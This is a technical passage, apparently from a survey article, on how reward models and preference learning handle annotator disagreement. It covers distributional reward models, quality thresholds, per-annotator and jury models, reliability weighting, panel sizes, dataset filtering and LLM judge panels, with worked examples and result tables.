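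Typical preference data are even less informative. In the part of HelpSteer2 that Khorasani and colleagues used for training, 6,764 of 6,765 prompts had a single pair of responses. The model has to fit two means and two spreads to the one vote share from each pair. If A had the spread of 0.2 and B the spread of 3, the predicted vote would still be 63%, because the formula adds the two variances. But the 1st percentiles would be 0.5 for A and −7.0 for B, so the cautious rule would pick A.

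More responses per prompt would help determine the spreads. With n responses, there are 2n unknowns and n(n − 1)/2 vote shares. The vote shares can't determine the shift or the scale, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns, and there are enough vote shares to match these only when n is at least 4. With fewer responses, the network has to estimate the spreads from patterns it has learned on other prompts.

Known preference strengths can sometimes determine the scale too. Khorasani and colleagues study a model in which each level of strength corresponds to a fixed margin. Suppose annotators prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each with a strength of 1. The first two true score differences must sum to the third, but the strengths don't, since 1 + 1 is not 1. This known mismatch is enough to determine the scale if the model's other quantities are also known. Excluding a record in each dataset that compares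 a response with itself, the researchers found such a mismatch on none of the HelpSteer2 prompts and on 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3.

### Two quality thresholds

In May 2026 Fang and colleagues proposed a remedy that uses judgments of single responses. They set two fixed levels of quality, τ₁ < τ₂, and for each response find the probability q₁ that its score reaches τ₁ and the probability q₂ that it reaches τ₂. In practice this means sorting judgments into bad, normal and good.

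Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve with shares q₁ and q₂ below them, so that z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂). The model then implies two equations, μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting one from the other gives

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁.

With thresholds at −1 and 1, Response A has a 74.8% probability of reaching the lower one and a 50% probability of reaching the upper one, so z₁ is 0.667 and z₂ is 0. The formulas correctly return a spread of 2 / 0.667 = 3 and a mean of −1 + 3 × 0.667 = 1. One threshold would not be enough, because a response that reaches it half the time has its mean at that threshold but could have any spread.

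Response B, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.2, shows the practical limit because its mean lies five standard deviations from both thresholds. Only about one judgment in 3.5 million would fall beyond each threshold, so a realistic sample would show that the spread is small but not how small. Fang and colleagues note that thresholds in the extremes carry little information and that thresholds too close together are nearly redundant.

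The training loss adds a term for the threshold labels to the usual term for vote shares. The proven error bound depends on the smaller dataset, so a huge collection of comparisons can't make up for having only a handful of threshold labels. In a simulation with known means and spreads, the two-threshold model recovered both, while a model trained only on comparisons did not. The two-threshold model kept an advantage even with 40% of the threshold labels corrupted.

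The table compares the 8-billion-parameter versions of models trained on several real datasets by their accuracy on the benchmarks RewardBench and PPE-P. The threshold labels came from a smaller Skywork reward model or from one of two DeepSeek language models.

| Model | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer2, RewardBench | HelpSteer2, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on vote shares | 72.6% | 60.4% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
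| Mean-and-variance | 78.3% | 60.9% | 88.2% | 60.4% |
| With Skywork thresholds | 82.9% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 61.5% |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Pro thresholds | 80.7% | 60.5% | 88.8% | 61.8% |
| With DeepSeek-V4-Flash thresholds | 83.1% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 61.3% |

The thresholds helped most for models trained on MultiPref and tested on RewardBench. Elsewhere the gains were about a point or less, and two of the three threshold models trained on HelpSteer2 did slightly worse on RewardBench than the plain mean-and-variance model.

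The thresholds also changed what the predicted spread measured, weakening its strong correlation with the predicted mean. If the spread were an exact linear function of the mean, ranking by a low percentile would either repeat the ranking by mean or reverse it, so the spread would add nothing. When Fang and colleagues used the two-threshold model to choose the best of up to 64 responses, lower percentiles gave better choices. In reinforcement learning, the model did not deteriorate as the plain mean-and-variance model had. A larger reward model, not people, scored both tests.

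### Thresholds without people

The proof assumes that q₁ and q₂ describe the same population as the votes. If 75% of people consider a response at least acceptable, q₁ should be 0.75. Fang and colleagues had no such data, so they used scores from DeepSeek judge models. Each judge rated a response from 1 to 10 on six qualities. Fang and colleagues combined the six ratings into one score, giving instruction-following and factual correctness a quarter of the weight each, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of all scores.

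This method gives every response one label from one judge, with the judge's randomness switched off, so the label doesn't vary from person to person. An answer about pet discipline that the judge rates "good" is labeled "good" whether everyone would agree or half the population would object. The spread that the model learns from these labels reflects how hard it is to predict the judge's verdict from the text. That difficulty may be greater for divisive responses, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Language-model judges also tend to pick a clear winner on pairs that divide people.

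The labels also carry information about quality that the ordinary models never received. The Skywork model that supplied some of them scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above any model it helped to train. The improvement could come from copying a stronger judge rather than from fixing the scale. A single-score model trained with the same labels would show how much each contributes, but the experiments don't include one. The researchers also didn't test whether the learned spreads identify the pairs that divided human annotators.

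Threshold labels could come from human ratings. HelpSteer2 already has several ratings of each response, so the labels could be the share of annotators who gave at least a 3 and the share who gave at least a 4. This may be why the rating classifier detected disagreement best in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

But ratings, unlike comparisons, also depend on how strict or generous each annotator is. Suppose annotators agree on which responses are better but differ enough in strictness that their scores for any one response have a spread of 2. If every annotator scores response A one point above response B, all of them will vote for A. A model that took the spread of 2 from the ratings and assumed independent scores would predict that only 64% of them do. The developer would see a dispute that doesn't exist, because the wide distributions would reflect how people use the scale.

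### Scales that follow length

A fitted scale can also reflect features of the text that are unrelated to disagreement. Khorasani and colleagues train assistants with a form of direct preference optimization that divides each score difference by a learned scale for the prompt. Here, a response's score is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments a language model processes, so longer responses tend to produce larger differences.

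They prove that variation in response length alone can distort the scale. In their example, two prompts each have responses averaging eight tokens, and the two responses in any comparison are the same length. That length is either 6 or 12 tokens for the first prompt, and either 7 or 10 for the second. Preference strengths and score differences per token are the same throughout, but the best-fitting scale is larger for the first prompt because its lengths vary more. Dividing each score by the response's length removes the effect in this case. The example is artificial, and the proof doesn't show how often real data behave this way.

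A reward model with a separate output for the spread doesn't add up scores token by token, so the proof doesn't apply to it. It could still learn to give long responses wide distributions. These would be hard to interpret, because taste in length was the most common cause of the split votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, so a spread that follows length will partly follow real disagreement. To tell real disagreement from a mere effect of length, a developer could check whether the model still finds divided pairs among responses of similar length.

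Khorasani and colleagues also tried learning the scale directly from human disagreement. For 36,299 comparisons in HelpSteer3, they measured how widely the annotators' graded preferences varied and trained small networks to predict that variation. On held-out comparisons, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.015 for a network that received only the prompt and 0.027 for one that also received the responses. The networks received a heavily compressed summary of the text, and a larger model might do better.

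Yet an assistant trained with the prompt-only network's almost uninformative scale beat one trained in the standard way on 56% of 400 test prompts, as judged by a reward model. The scale evidently helped for a reason other than tracking disagreement. The same could be true of the gains from quality thresholds, so an assistant's better responses are not evidence that its reward model has learned where people differ.

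## Modelling each annotator

Soft labels and distributional preference learning both work with anonymous votes, so neither can show whether someone who dissented on one question also dissented on similar ones. Another approach is to record who cast each vote and train a model to predict each annotator's vote separately. The developer can then judge how contested a question is from how much the predictions differ.

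Suppose such a model predicts how ten people will vote on a pair of responses, A and B. If it gives each person a 50% chance of preferring A, its predictions show no stable difference between them. If it gives five people a 95% chance and the other five a 5% chance, the expected vote is still even, but the predictions show two camps. The measure of persistent disagreement introduced earlier, τ, is 0 in the first case and 0.81 in the second. The model learns each person's tendencies from their votes on similar questions, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

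This estimate depends on how accurate the individual predictions are. With little data about each person, a model tends to predict that everyone votes like the average. If it moved all ten predictions halfway towards 50%, τ would fall from 0.81 to 0.20, and a real dispute would look mild. If a model instead memorises a few chance votes, its predictions show camps that don't exist.

### One network, many annotators

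Researchers developed the basic designs before 2025, mostly to classify single texts, such as possibly toxic comments. In the simplest design, which *Beyond Consensus* calls task-based, a shared network turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a prediction of her label. Each label trains both the shared network and the output layer of the annotator who gave it. A reward model could work the same way, computing a score r_j for annotator j and predicting that she prefers A to B with probability σ(r_j(A) − r_j(B)).

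Learning a separate output for each annotator takes a lot of data from each one. The shared part of a model like Llama-3-8B produces 4,096 numbers, so each annotator's output would have 4,096 weights, but MultiPref's 227 annotators cast an average of 184 votes each.

Annotator embeddings reduce this problem. The model learns an embedding, a short list of numbers, for each annotator, and one shared output layer combines it with the embedding of the text. Annotators who vote alike get similar embeddings, so predictions for someone with few votes also draw on the votes of similar annotators. *Beyond Consensus* reports that this design can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each. It also finds that this kind of partial sharing tends to work better than either one model for everyone or a separate model for each person.

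### Choosing a panel

Once a model can predict individual votes, somebody has to decide whose votes to count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, made that choice explicit for a toxicity classifier. It works in four steps:

1. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
2. The system draws annotators with those traits from the dataset.
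3. It predicts how each of them would rate a new comment, from the comment's text, the annotator's embedding and her demographic traits.
4. It repeats the draw many times and combines the results into a verdict.

The system might predict that 58% of this jury would call the comment toxic. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, which is another way to measure how contested the comment is.

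The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives each comment a single rating. Eighteen moderators of online communities each designed a jury, and their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's default mix. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

A reward model with a jury could output an 8 to 4 vote instead of only a margin. Someone would still have to choose the jury, but ordinary pooled training also uses one in effect, made up of whoever happened to annotate the data.

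### Groups, known and inferred

Some designs predict by group instead of by person. In a demographic mixture, the network contains several sub-networks, called experts, and an annotator's traits determine how much each expert contributes to the prediction of her vote. This helps with people who have cast few votes, but traits such as age, gender or nationality explain only part of what people prefer. Suppose that, in two equally large groups, 60% of one and 40% of the other prefer the blunter of two answers. Group membership then accounts for only 4% of the variance in votes, despite the gap of 20 percentage points. *Beyond Consensus* cites studies in which adding demographic traits improved predictions only slightly, and one in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

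A model can also infer the groups from the votes. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each annotator belongs to one of K hidden types, and train an assistant for each type:

1. Start with K copies of the assistant and an estimate of how common each type is.
2. For each annotator, calculate how probable her recorded choices are under each copy. These probabilities, multiplied by how common each type is, give the chance that she belongs to each type.
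3. Retrain each copy on everyone's choices, weighting each person by her chance of belonging to that type. Update how common the types are, and return to step 2.

Suppose an annotator has made three choices. The first copy gives those choices probabilities of 80%, 70% and 90%, which multiply to 0.504, and the second gives them 40%, 50% and 30%, which multiply to 0.06. If both types of annotator are equally common, she has an 89% chance of belonging to the first type, so her choices mostly train the first copy.

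The test used simulated users whose answers to survey questions matched the proportions in national polls. Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 questions. The table shows how often the best assistant for each country preferred the answer that test users chose.

| Country | One assistant for everyone | Inferred types | Known countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
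| Indonesia | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

Inferring annotator types improved predictions for two countries and worsened them for the other two. Chidambaram and colleagues gave more weight to the reward margins, which rose for all four, but a larger margin does not mean a better prediction. Even training on the known countries made little difference, probably because people within a country also disagree.

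### When dissent counts as error

Other researchers use annotators' identities for the opposite purpose, which is to give less weight to people who disagree with the rest. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair of responses has one true preference, and that each annotator reports it correctly with a probability η, her reliability. If the model currently gives a probability of p to the response she chose, the probability that her vote is correct is

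w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The model then trains on her vote with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w. Her new reliability is the average of w over all her votes, and the process repeats.

The method can catch labelling mistakes. One prompt in the data asked for the topic of a text as a single number. The response labelled as better gave the right number, but then answered further questions nobody had asked. The method gave that label a 3.7% chance of being correct.

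The method treats a consistent minority in the same way. Suppose ten annotators compare many pairs of answers, one detailed and one brief in each pair. Eight always prefer the detailed answer and two always prefer the brief one. Each annotator's reliability starts at 0.9, the value Cao and colleagues used in their main experiments. The model starts with no preference and fits its training data exactly in each round.

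| Round | Predicted vote for the detailed answer | Reliability of each of the eight | Reliability of each of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 82% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 98.6% | over 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | over 0.99 | 0.001 |

The true vote share is 80%, and training on every vote without reliability weights would give a prediction of 80%. With the weights, the prediction rises past 80% towards certainty, because each drop in the minority's estimated reliability makes the majority look more correct, which lowers the minority's reliability further. By the fourth round, each of the two dissenters' votes for a brief answer counts 94% as a vote for the detailed one.

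The outcome depends on how often the same two people disagree with the others. If they disagreed on only one pair in ten, the calculation would settle on full reliability for everyone and keep the 80% share on the disputed pairs. If they disagreed on three pairs in ten, it would again approach a unanimous prediction, and their reliability would settle at 0.7. The method therefore mostly risks discounting people who disagree with the majority on many questions. Real training updates the reliabilities gradually, so the changes would be slower than in the table.

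A developer can find a consistent minority by looking for annotators with very low reliability. Someone who clicks at random agrees with the supposed true preference half the time, so an annotator with a reliability near 0 consistently prefers the opposite. But an annotator with a reliability of 0.7 could be a careful person who dissents on three pairs in ten or someone who clicks at random 60% of the time.

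### Evidence for reliability weighting

On MultiPref, the method gave most of the 227 annotators a reliability near 1 and a smaller group much lower values. Cao and colleagues call the smaller group noisy, but they identified it by its systematic disagreement with the model, and a consistent minority would also disagree systematically. They prove that the method recovers the true reliabilities if the model already matches the true preferences, a result that is useful only where a single true preference exists.

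Assistants trained with reliability weights did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares an assistant's answers with reference answers. The length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for an assistant based on Llama-3-8B, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for one based on Mistral-7B. But language-model judges often pick a clear winner where people are divided, so these scores could improve even if training erased a minority's view.

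Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a more detailed version of the same idea. For each annotator, they estimate how often she votes for A, B or a tie when the true preference is A, when it is B, and when it is a tie. Her reliability is her average rate of correct answers across the three cases. Mean reliability on MultiPref was 0.646. Most annotators who scored below 0.4 had given very few labels, too few to tell whether they were careless.

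The estimated true preferences were ties for 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, compared with 12% in each by a simple vote count. Huang and colleagues drop these pairs from training. This avoids teaching the assistant a preference that the votes don't support, but it treats a firm dispute the same as a pair that nobody cares about. The remaining pairs get less weight if reliable annotators disagree about them. With this method, the win rate of a Llama-3-8B assistant on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 35.6% to 38.3%.

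HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each rating's position in the record in place of an annotator ID. They acknowledge that this adds noise. If the first position contains ratings from many people, the reliability estimated for that position doesn't describe any one of them.

Reliability weighting makes sense where a question has a right answer, such as whether a program runs, or where some people barely read the responses. *Users as Annotators* (2025) applies it to chatbot users who compare two answers, and separates attentive users from casual ones.

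Perspective modelling tries to predict each person's view instead of correcting it, so it has the reverse weakness of preserving bad habits along with real preferences. It would keep the two dissenters' preference for brief answers, but if the model could see the order of the responses, it would also keep an annotator's habit of always clicking the one on the left. A developer can test for stable tendencies by hiding some of a person's votes and checking whether her other votes help to predict them. If they do, her dissent isn't random, but someone still has to find out whether it comes from a considered view or a bad habit.

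### What two labels from one person make possible

Anonymous votes aren't enough to estimate average utility, but Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each person allow an approximate correction. Suppose half of all users have a margin of 0 between responses A and B, and the other half have a margin of 2 in favour of A. The groups choose A 50% and 88% of the time, so A gets 69% of the pooled vote. Ordinary training then fits a margin of 0.80, although the average is 1. The logistic function flattens at high margins, so the second group's strong preference raises A's vote share too little for the fitted margin to reach the average.

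The correction estimates how much the variation between users has distorted the vote:

pooled vote share ≈ σ(h) + ½σ″(h)V,

where h is the average margin, V is the variance of the margin across users, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, which is negative when h is positive. Ordinary training in effect sets V to 0.

V is estimated using a second model, trained on pairs of comparisons by the same user. It predicts the chance that one user would choose the first response in both comparisons. When the two comparisons are identical, its prediction is the average of the squared vote probabilities, which is 0.513 in this example. Subtracting 0.477, the square of the pooled share, leaves 0.036, the variance of the vote probabilities. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic function gives an estimate of about 0.95 for V. The corrected formula then gives an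 average margin of 1.01, close to the true value of 1.

The two labels can be for different questions, so they are easier to collect than repeat answers to one question. But the second model then has to estimate from them how consistently people would answer the same question twice.

The approximation fails when users differ too much. In the college-aid example, mentioning the grant has a margin of 10 for a fifth of the customers and −1 for the rest. The formula would give it −16% of their votes, which is impossible. Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in a small simulation with 40 prompts and three types of user. In that simulation, the correction moved the assistant from the middling responses that ordinary training favoured towards those with the highest average utility.

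### Feedback from every type of user

If a representative of every user type judges each pair, the pairs on which they all agree are enough to calculate the average margin exactly. In the example with margins of 0 and 2, both types choose A 44% of the time and both choose B 6% of the time. The ratio of the unrounded figures is e², or about 7.39. Dividing the exponent, 2, by the number of types, also 2, gives the average margin of 1.

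Shirali and colleagues turn this into a loss for training an assistant directly on the votes. They prove that training with this loss produces the assistant with the best average utility if each type follows the Bradley-Terry model. But the loss discards every judgment on which the types disagreed. They also prove that, with more than three types, every direct loss with this guarantee must discard those judgments.

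The method therefore discards the most data on contested questions. If two types have margins of 4 and −4, they agree only 3.5% of the time, so the loss would exclude more than 96% of their judgments. The few cases of agreement would correctly give an average margin of 0, but would give an assistant trained on them no sign that its users hold strong opposing views.

On HH-RLHF with the three simulated user types described earlier, the loss raised a reward model's agreement with the average utility from 89.6% to 93.9% of test pairs. For an assistant trained without a separate reward model, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The researchers obtained the labels by drawing new votes for each pair until all three types agreed. Real annotators with firm views might never agree, even if asked repeatedly.

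Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical method that uses all the votes. The developer trains a reward model for each annotator type, averages the models' scores and relabels the data using those averages. Several models take more compute to train and more space to store, but the developer could also compare their scores to see where the types disagree.

### Choosing among three responses

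If nobody knows the annotators' types, whether they can be inferred from the votes depends on how many responses each question offers. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which each person answers one question and each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and politeness. They prove that choices between two responses can't identify how the weights vary across the population, even with infinitely many people, but that choices among three can under mild conditions.

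Take again a population in which half the people prefer long summaries and half prefer short ones, so that every choice between two splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. Now let people choose among a short, a medium and a long summary. If the long summary's score is 2 for the first half, the medium's 0 and the short's −2, with the signs reversed for the second half, the two populations give different results:

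| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed halves | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares about length | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The medium summary reveals the two camps because few people in either one choose it. Each person still gives only one answer, and the developer doesn't need to know who gave it.

The proof requires that responses vary enough in every feature and that people's preferences be unrelated to which responses they see. Choices between two responses can also work, but each person would need to make at least as many varied comparisons as the reward has features, which is unrealistic for a large neural network.

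Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose once among phrases describing a person. The table shows how often the best assistant for each personality predicted that personality's choices.

| Training | First opposite | Second opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
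| Types inferred from choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Types inferred from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Known types | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A third option helped for the two opposed personalities, but the results were still far worse than when the types were known. Even if the types can be identified with unlimited data, a realistic amount may not be enough.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming types or linear rewards. In their model, the utilities people assign to different responses follow bell curves and can be correlated, so someone who likes one response may be more likely to like another. They prove that pairwise choices can't determine these correlations, but that having people choose the best of three responses is enough. Distributional preference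 learning usually assumes that the scores of two responses are independent, and no number of pairwise votes could check that assumption.

In one simulation with strongly correlated tastes, a model trained on choices among three options correctly predicted 79% of new choices, while one trained on choices between two did no better than guessing. The benefit was smaller on real ratings of films, jokes and sushi. For one set of Netflix films, accuracy was 61% with choices among three and 56% with choices between two, but a standard model that ignores correlations also reached 61%.

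Correlations can matter even when modelling them barely changes accuracy, as the sushi data show. The best two-item menu under the standard model was two kinds of tuna, while under the correlated model it was tuna and sea urchin, which is divisive and tends to appeal to people who like tuna less. More people found their favourite on the second menu. An assistant that offers two answers to a contested question faces the same choice, and using average scores alone would lead it to give two versions of the popular answer.

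The number of observations needed grows with the square of the number of items. This is manageable for ten kinds of sushi, but a chatbot's responses are almost all new, so a reward model would have to infer the correlations from the text.

### What identity data cost

All methods that model individual annotators need several votes from each one. Paid annotators may cast hundreds, but a chatbot user may vote only once. Developers can ask fewer people to judge more pairs each, but then the panel represents fewer points of view.

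New users are also difficult to model. A model with a separate output for each annotator has none for someone who wasn't in the training data, and an embedding model has to estimate her embedding from her first few choices. If each of two equally common types chooses its own side 75% of the time, one choice identifies a new user's type with 75% confidence, and three matching choices raise this to 96%. This works only for questions on which the types differ, so her preference between a correct and an incorrect sum wouldn't help identify her type. Demographic traits are available sooner, but using them means guessing her opinion from her group.

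Modelling each annotator can also reduce privacy. The model needs only a code for each annotator, but a long series of votes on religion, politics and sex can reveal a lot about the person behind it. The model can also predict an annotator's opinion on questions she never agreed to answer. Huang and colleagues point out that many public preference datasets leave out annotators' identities. This protects the annotators but prevents other researchers from checking whether a split vote came from the same people each time.

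## Few votes, a chosen pool and unfamiliar questions

Recording who cast each vote doesn't help much if only four people vote on a pair, or if hardly any annotators hold a view that half the public holds. These limits come from the data, so soft labels, distributional preference learning and annotator models all share them.

### What four votes can show

Four annotators chosen at random from an evenly divided population all vote the same way 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴). If 90% of the population prefers A, the four still split 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). A developer who treats every split vote as a contested question will miss some pairs on which the population is evenly divided and flag many on which it nearly agrees.

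The false alarms can easily outnumber the real disputes. In a hypothetical dataset, people split evenly on 10% of pairs and 90 to 10 on the rest. If each pair gets four votes, the 90 to 10 pairs would make up 78% of the pairs with any dissent and 54% of the 2 to 2 ties.

More votes make this worse for a developer who looks for any dissent, because a large panel nearly always includes a dissenter, but they help one who looks at the size of the minority. In the last two columns, a pair counts as contested if the smaller side has at least 30% of the votes.

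| Votes per pair | Even split looks unanimous | 90–10 split shows dissent | Rule misses an even split | Rule flags a 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 34% | 62.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 65% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 88% | 4% | 1% |

Small panels also understate disagreement on average. In an evenly divided population, two random people disagree 50% of the time, but the vote shares of four-person panels imply an average of 37.5%. Multiplying by 4/3 corrects the average, but it can't identify which response pairs the panels got wrong.

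Many preference datasets have fewer than four annotations per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues kept only one of MultiPref's four annotations for each pair to imitate typical RLHF data.

### How many votes are enough

The answer depends on what the model has to get right. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used the 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels, on which Singh and colleagues had tested soft labels. Kohli trained networks on vote shares from random subsets of the labels, then measured on new items how closely the predictions matched the full vote and how well the networks' uncertainty tracked the annotators' disagreement. The middle columns show how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-vote soft labels each subset achieved.

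| Votes per item | Match to the full vote | Tracking of disagreement | Correlation with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0% | 0% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 0.61 |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 0.63 |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.65 |

About 10 votes were enough to match the distribution, but finding the contested items took 20 to 50. The match depends mostly on the share of the most popular label, which can be estimated fairly well from a few votes. Ranking items by disagreement also requires estimating the smaller shares.

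Kohli found the same pattern on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Three votes gave 90% of the improvement in matching the vote but only 62% of that in tracking disagreement. Neither dataset contains preference comparisons, so the figures are only a rough guide for reward models.

A trained network can track disagreement better than the votes it learned from. The disagreement among three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the disagreement among 100, but networks trained on three votes per item reached 0.57 on new items, presumably because they average over similar ones. Training can therefore work with few votes per item, as it did when Li and colleagues collected single votes on many prompts, but testing whether a model recognises contested questions requires many votes on each test question.

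Two other studies give figures in the same range or higher. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) concludes that 20 annotators per item are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate of how polarised the annotators are, although some variability remained however many it used. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studies how to divide a budget between items and raters when comparing AI systems. When its simulations accounted for each rater's habits across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

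### Dissent that the filters remove

Some datasets include only some of the votes collected. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of each pair on a six-point scale with no midpoint. As with HelpSteer2, they kept the three that agreed most closely, and they dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2 points. They explain that such a pair was probably "overly subjective", or that the annotators had missed something important.

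This filter can make an even split look like consensus. Suppose five annotators judge a pair and each considers one response clearly better. At least three must prefer the same response, so the three votes that agree most are unanimous, however divided the population is. If only three annotators judge the pair and they split 2 to 1, the filter drops it. In both cases, the filtered training data contains no firm disagreement.

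After filtering, HelpSteer3's agreement statistic was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filter, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The filter is reasonable for coding questions, where a dissenter has often overlooked a bug. But the high agreement after filtering isn't evidence that people rarely disagree about the prompts.

### Two pools, one ranking

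Annotation pools can also disagree with each other. Jha compared MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. On MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, its authors and outside experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable pairs.

These reversals don't necessarily mean that the groups have different tastes, because each label rests on only two votes. If a single population split 80 to 20 on every comparison, two unanimous pairs of annotators drawn from it would still choose opposite winners 11% of the time. Randomly dividing the same four annotators into two groups would show how much of the 9.2% is chance, but Jha doesn't report that check.

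The six chatbots in MultiPref ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers supplied the labels. A ranking depends on each chatbot's average win rate, so reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two chatbots are compared 1,000 times. If replacing the experts with crowdworkers turns 46 of the first chatbot's wins into losses and 46 of its losses into wins, the winner changes in 9.2% of comparisons, but both win rates stay the same.

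Luck also helped keep the ranking stable. Switching groups changed the chatbots' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, and two neighbouring chatbots were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that these two had a 38% chance of swapping places and the ranking as a whole had a 28% chance of changing. With ten chatbots spread evenly over the same range, the chance of a change in the ranking would be 86%, and with twenty, over 99.9%.

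A reward model trains on the individual labels, including the ones that cancel out in the averages, so a developer who checks only the ranking could miss how the choice of whom to hire affects the model.

Few public datasets allow even this comparison. PRISM records who its participants were, but each person rated responses only in their own conversations. No two people judged the same item, so the data can't show that any particular question is contested.

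| Dataset | People per item | What the data can't show |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | Whether a 2 to 2 vote reflects an even split |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | Whether the same people dissent each time |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 to 5, with 3 kept | The dissent that the filter removed |
| PRISM | 1 | Whether two people disagree about an item |

### Questions that divide the public but not the pool

Suppose half the public accepts some physical discipline of pets, but only 5% of a company's annotators do. Four annotators would all agree 81% of the time, and even a million votes from the same pool would split about 95 to 5. A soft label, a predicted spread and a model of each annotator would all indicate near-consensus, which is accurate for the pool but not for the public.

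Pollsters correct for such gaps by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Suppose rural people make up half the public but only 5 of 100 annotators. Each rural annotator would get a weight of 10, and each of the others about 0.53. The 100 weighted votes would then be about as informative as 19 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula from survey statistics. The correction assumes that the five resemble rural people who don't do annotation work. If the pool contains no rural people, weighting can't correct for their absence.

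The choice of responses can hide disagreement in the same way. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses to everyday prompts, including responses that expressed opposing values. If the prompt was "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, some people might prefer religious comfort and others a secular reply. Preferences varied widely within every country.

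Responses from 21 language models varied much less. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, a position that matched only 41% of participants' preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four responses from the same model expressed traditional values, or none stressed economic and physical security. If both responses to the grieving user are secular, annotators may vote the same way whether they are religious or not, and the dataset will record agreement.

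The survey shows that a developer can miss a disagreement by never offering the relevant choice. It doesn't measure how often ordinary responses would divide people, because the researchers wrote its responses to bring out differences in values. They found a simple remedy that worked fairly well. When they asked a model for four responses "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%. Their Community Alignment dataset uses this method and has at least ten annotators for 2,582 sets of responses.

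### Can language models cast the missing votes?

Language models could supply extra votes at almost no cost, and developers already use them to judge responses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much a panel of them adds. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 sentence pairs that had 100 human labels each. Kohli counted a label as an error if it differed from the human majority, and measured how strongly the models' errors were correlated. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

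n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. On preference pairs from RewardBench, they were equivalent to 1.99. Adding models hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.391 the number of independent votes cannot exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed on a sentence pair, they contradicted the human majority 9.1% of the time.

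The panel's disagreement correlated only weakly with human disagreement, at 0.30. The accuracy figure doesn't measure this, because a panel that is often wrong could still split on the same items as people do. Kohli's small networks trained on three human votes per item reached 0.57 on a larger set that included these sentence pairs, but they had the advantage of training on similar items.

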